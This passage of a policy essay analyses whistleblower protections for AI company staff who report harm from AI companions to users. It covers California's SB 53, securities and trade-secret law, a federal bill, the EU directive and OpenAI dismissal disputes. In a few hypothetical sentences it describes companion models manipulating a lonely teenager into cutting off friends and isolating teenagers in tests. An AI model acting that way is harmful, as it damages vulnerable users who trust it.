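The law also protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when they come from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI thinks the quoted phrase could cover most staff whose work relates to AI safety, or only a small team. An employee who studies loneliness might be excluded under either reading.

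SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of just two such developers, OpenAI and xAI. There may be more by now, but a small company that builds a companion on another company's model would still be exempt.

SB 53's procedures are much better than its definitions. The largest developers must let covered employees report anonymously and must give those who report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in a report. If the same system covered companion harms, directors would find it hard to claim that they hadn't been told about reported harms.

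An employee who sues only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits SB 53 with requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. California could keep all of this and add a category for serious harm to users.

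### Securities law and OpenAI's exit agreements

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so a researcher who sent an internal memo to a newspaper or a bereaved family couldn't rely on it.

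Other securities laws protect employees from retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act covers people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers internal reports of securities fraud, shareholder fraud or SEC rule violations at publicly traded companies, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains.

These laws cover harm to users only indirectly. The researcher would have to connect her memo to something the company told investors, such as a claim that it had solved its problems with teenage users. Frances Haugen did this when she gave Facebook's documents to the SEC. This approach works best when teenagers matter to a company's revenue, because investors would then care whether the claim was true.

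OpenAI's exit agreements show how a contract can deter people from disclosing evidence. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

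In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. Such terms would be hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

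Sam Altman said in August 2024 that OpenAI had voided those terms for current and former staff, along with provisions that let it cancel vested equity. The company later published its internal policy on raising concerns. These changes remove a large financial threat, but they don't give employees a right to tell the public about a harmful product. Employees still have ordinary confidentiality duties, and a company can change its policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

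### Trade secrets and copied documents

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from trade secret claims under federal and state law. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The employee can also include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity applies regardless of how many people were harmed, but it doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist or a warning about harm that the employee doesn't suspect is illegal.

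It doesn't excuse breaking into files she has no permission to open. Courts also disagree about how far whistleblowers may copy documents in breach of their contracts. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against an employee who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files while investigating suspected fraud. The judges saw some merit in protecting whistleblowers who take documents, but declined to protect such "vast and indiscriminate" copying.

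The researcher would be much safer taking one memo she wrote herself than the safety team's whole folder. She would be safer still leaving the memo where it was and describing it to a lawyer, who could advise her and ask the company to preserve it. Forwarding it to her personal email could give the company a reason to dismiss her that is unrelated to the memo's contents.

### The proposed federal law

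The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with Chris Coons and four others, would fill much of the gap in California's law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

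The researcher could tell a manager, a regulator or any member of Congress. If the company retaliated, she could seek her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

A companion that makes thousands of teenagers dependent on it could reasonably count as a danger to public health, but harm to one user is a harder case. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts interpreting the same phrase in the law for federal employees haven't required a catastrophe, but the danger must still be to the public. The researcher could argue that a fault found in 24 of 200 test conversations threatens every vulnerable teenager who uses the model. A moderator who saw one alarming chat would have a weaker claim.

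The words "failure to appropriately respond" may cause more trouble. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Congress delete them. It argues that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. In the example, the vice-president might say that monitoring the model after launch was a response.

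The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals in August 2026.

Newer bills concentrate on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, and reports that none would override stronger state laws. California could therefore widen its own protections without waiting for Congress.

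### European protection

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is broader than the American laws in several ways. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's disclosure. The employer has to prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report.

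The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Harm to one person can be enough. An employee who reasonably believed that a companion was manipulating a lonely 14-year-old into cutting off his friends could report it. It is less clear that ordinary flattery or warmth would break the ban. The directive also covers breaches of EU rules on consumer protection, product safety and personal data, and those rules may fit some companion harms better.

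The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, but she must normally have reported to the authorities first and received no adequate response in time. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, that the authorities would not deal with the problem, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation. She is not liable for obtaining the information unless doing so was itself a crime.

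These rights operate through each member state's law. They would help a researcher in a company's Dublin office, but probably wouldn't stop the company from dismissing her colleague in San Francisco.

### Two disputes over dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had, weeks earlier, objected to a planned "adult mode" and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied that her warnings were the reason and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. Sayidali and colleagues report that she flatly denies the accusation, and they acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

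This is the dispute closest to AI companions. The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish OpenAI's reason, because an employee who raises a valid concern may also have broken a workplace rule. When the discrimination complaint began and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints would be better evidence. Her objections could also matter to a future plaintiff, since they may show what a named executive told colleagues about the risk to children before a launch.

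The second dispute began when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that the researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. They also warned that their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns.

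Both sides could be partly right, since a company may enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against its critics. An independent investigator would need to know what information the researchers handled, who received it and how the company treated other staff who broke the same rule. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

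### What a better law would include

A law written for AI companions could start with this definition of a protected report:

> Information that the person reasonably believes shows a substantial and specific danger of death, serious injury or serious psychological harm to one or more users.

The words "one or more" avoid SB 53's problem with separate incidents. "Substantial and specific" would exclude a vague message that companions might be unhealthy, but include test results showing that a particular model repeatedly isolated teenagers. The employee wouldn't have to identify a broken law or prove that the company had responded badly.

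The law should cover contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees. Gitau and colleagues point out that an independent testing organisation may work with an AI company without being paid by it, so the organisation's staff could fall outside the federal bill. They suggest covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

Anonymous reports should go to somebody outside the product team. In a team of four, a manager can easily guess who wrote about a test that only one person ran. The company should therefore give the report to directors without unnecessary details about its author, and employees should also be able to send it to an outside body.

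The burden of proof can largely follow SB 53. Gitau and colleagues also recommend presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise. California's general law already includes such a presumption. That presumption might have helped the executive dismissed in January, but only if her objections concerned a violation of the law.

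Compensation for whistleblowers needs to cover equity as well as cash, and Gitau and colleagues want the law to include it explicitly. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court doubled the cash half alone, an engineer out of work for a year would recover only about what she had lost. Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting people whose visas depend on their employer and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

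Whether to offer rewards is a harder choice, because a large reward could make up for a lost career but could also tempt someone to let a problem grow before reporting it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At 10%, an insider whose evidence led to a penalty the size of New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta would receive $37.5 million. A law could follow the SEC in reducing the reward when someone unreasonably delays reporting, and could pay nothing extra for taking more documents than necessary.

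User chats need stricter disclosure rules than memos. A whistleblower should normally give a regulator counts, dates and conversation IDs, and let the regulator demand the text. If only the text can show an urgent danger, the law could protect her for giving a short extract, with names removed, to a regulator or an independent custodian. She shouldn't be free to give a user's conversation to a journalist without the user's consent.

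### What employers fear

Companies have good reason to protect their models, security measures and unreleased products. An employee who publishes a method for defeating a suicide filter could put users in danger. But a confidential report to a regulator carries much less risk, and few companies could plausibly claim that an internal message rejecting a proposal to remind users to take breaks is a valuable secret. Companies should still be able to discipline an employee who takes material unrelated to her concern.

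Privacy is a stronger objection because users never agreed to have their chats used as evidence in a workplace dispute. The limits on chats would address most of this objection. They would also stop a company from citing privacy to punish an employee who had reported only the number of teenagers affected.

Some reports will be wrong, for example because a researcher misunderstood a test or didn't know that another team had already fixed the problem. A wrong report to a manager usually wastes a few hours, but one in a newspaper can frighten families and damage a company unfairly. That is a good reason to protect internal and official reports first, and public ones only when those have failed or the danger is urgent. The risk of error doesn't justify requiring certainty, because employees often can't see the records that would settle the matter.

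Employers might also respond by letting fewer people see safety results. Meta's researchers say the company did this after Haugen's disclosures. Whistleblower protection can't prevent this response and may even encourage it, so the protection works best alongside a duty to test for harm and show the results to the people who approve a launch.
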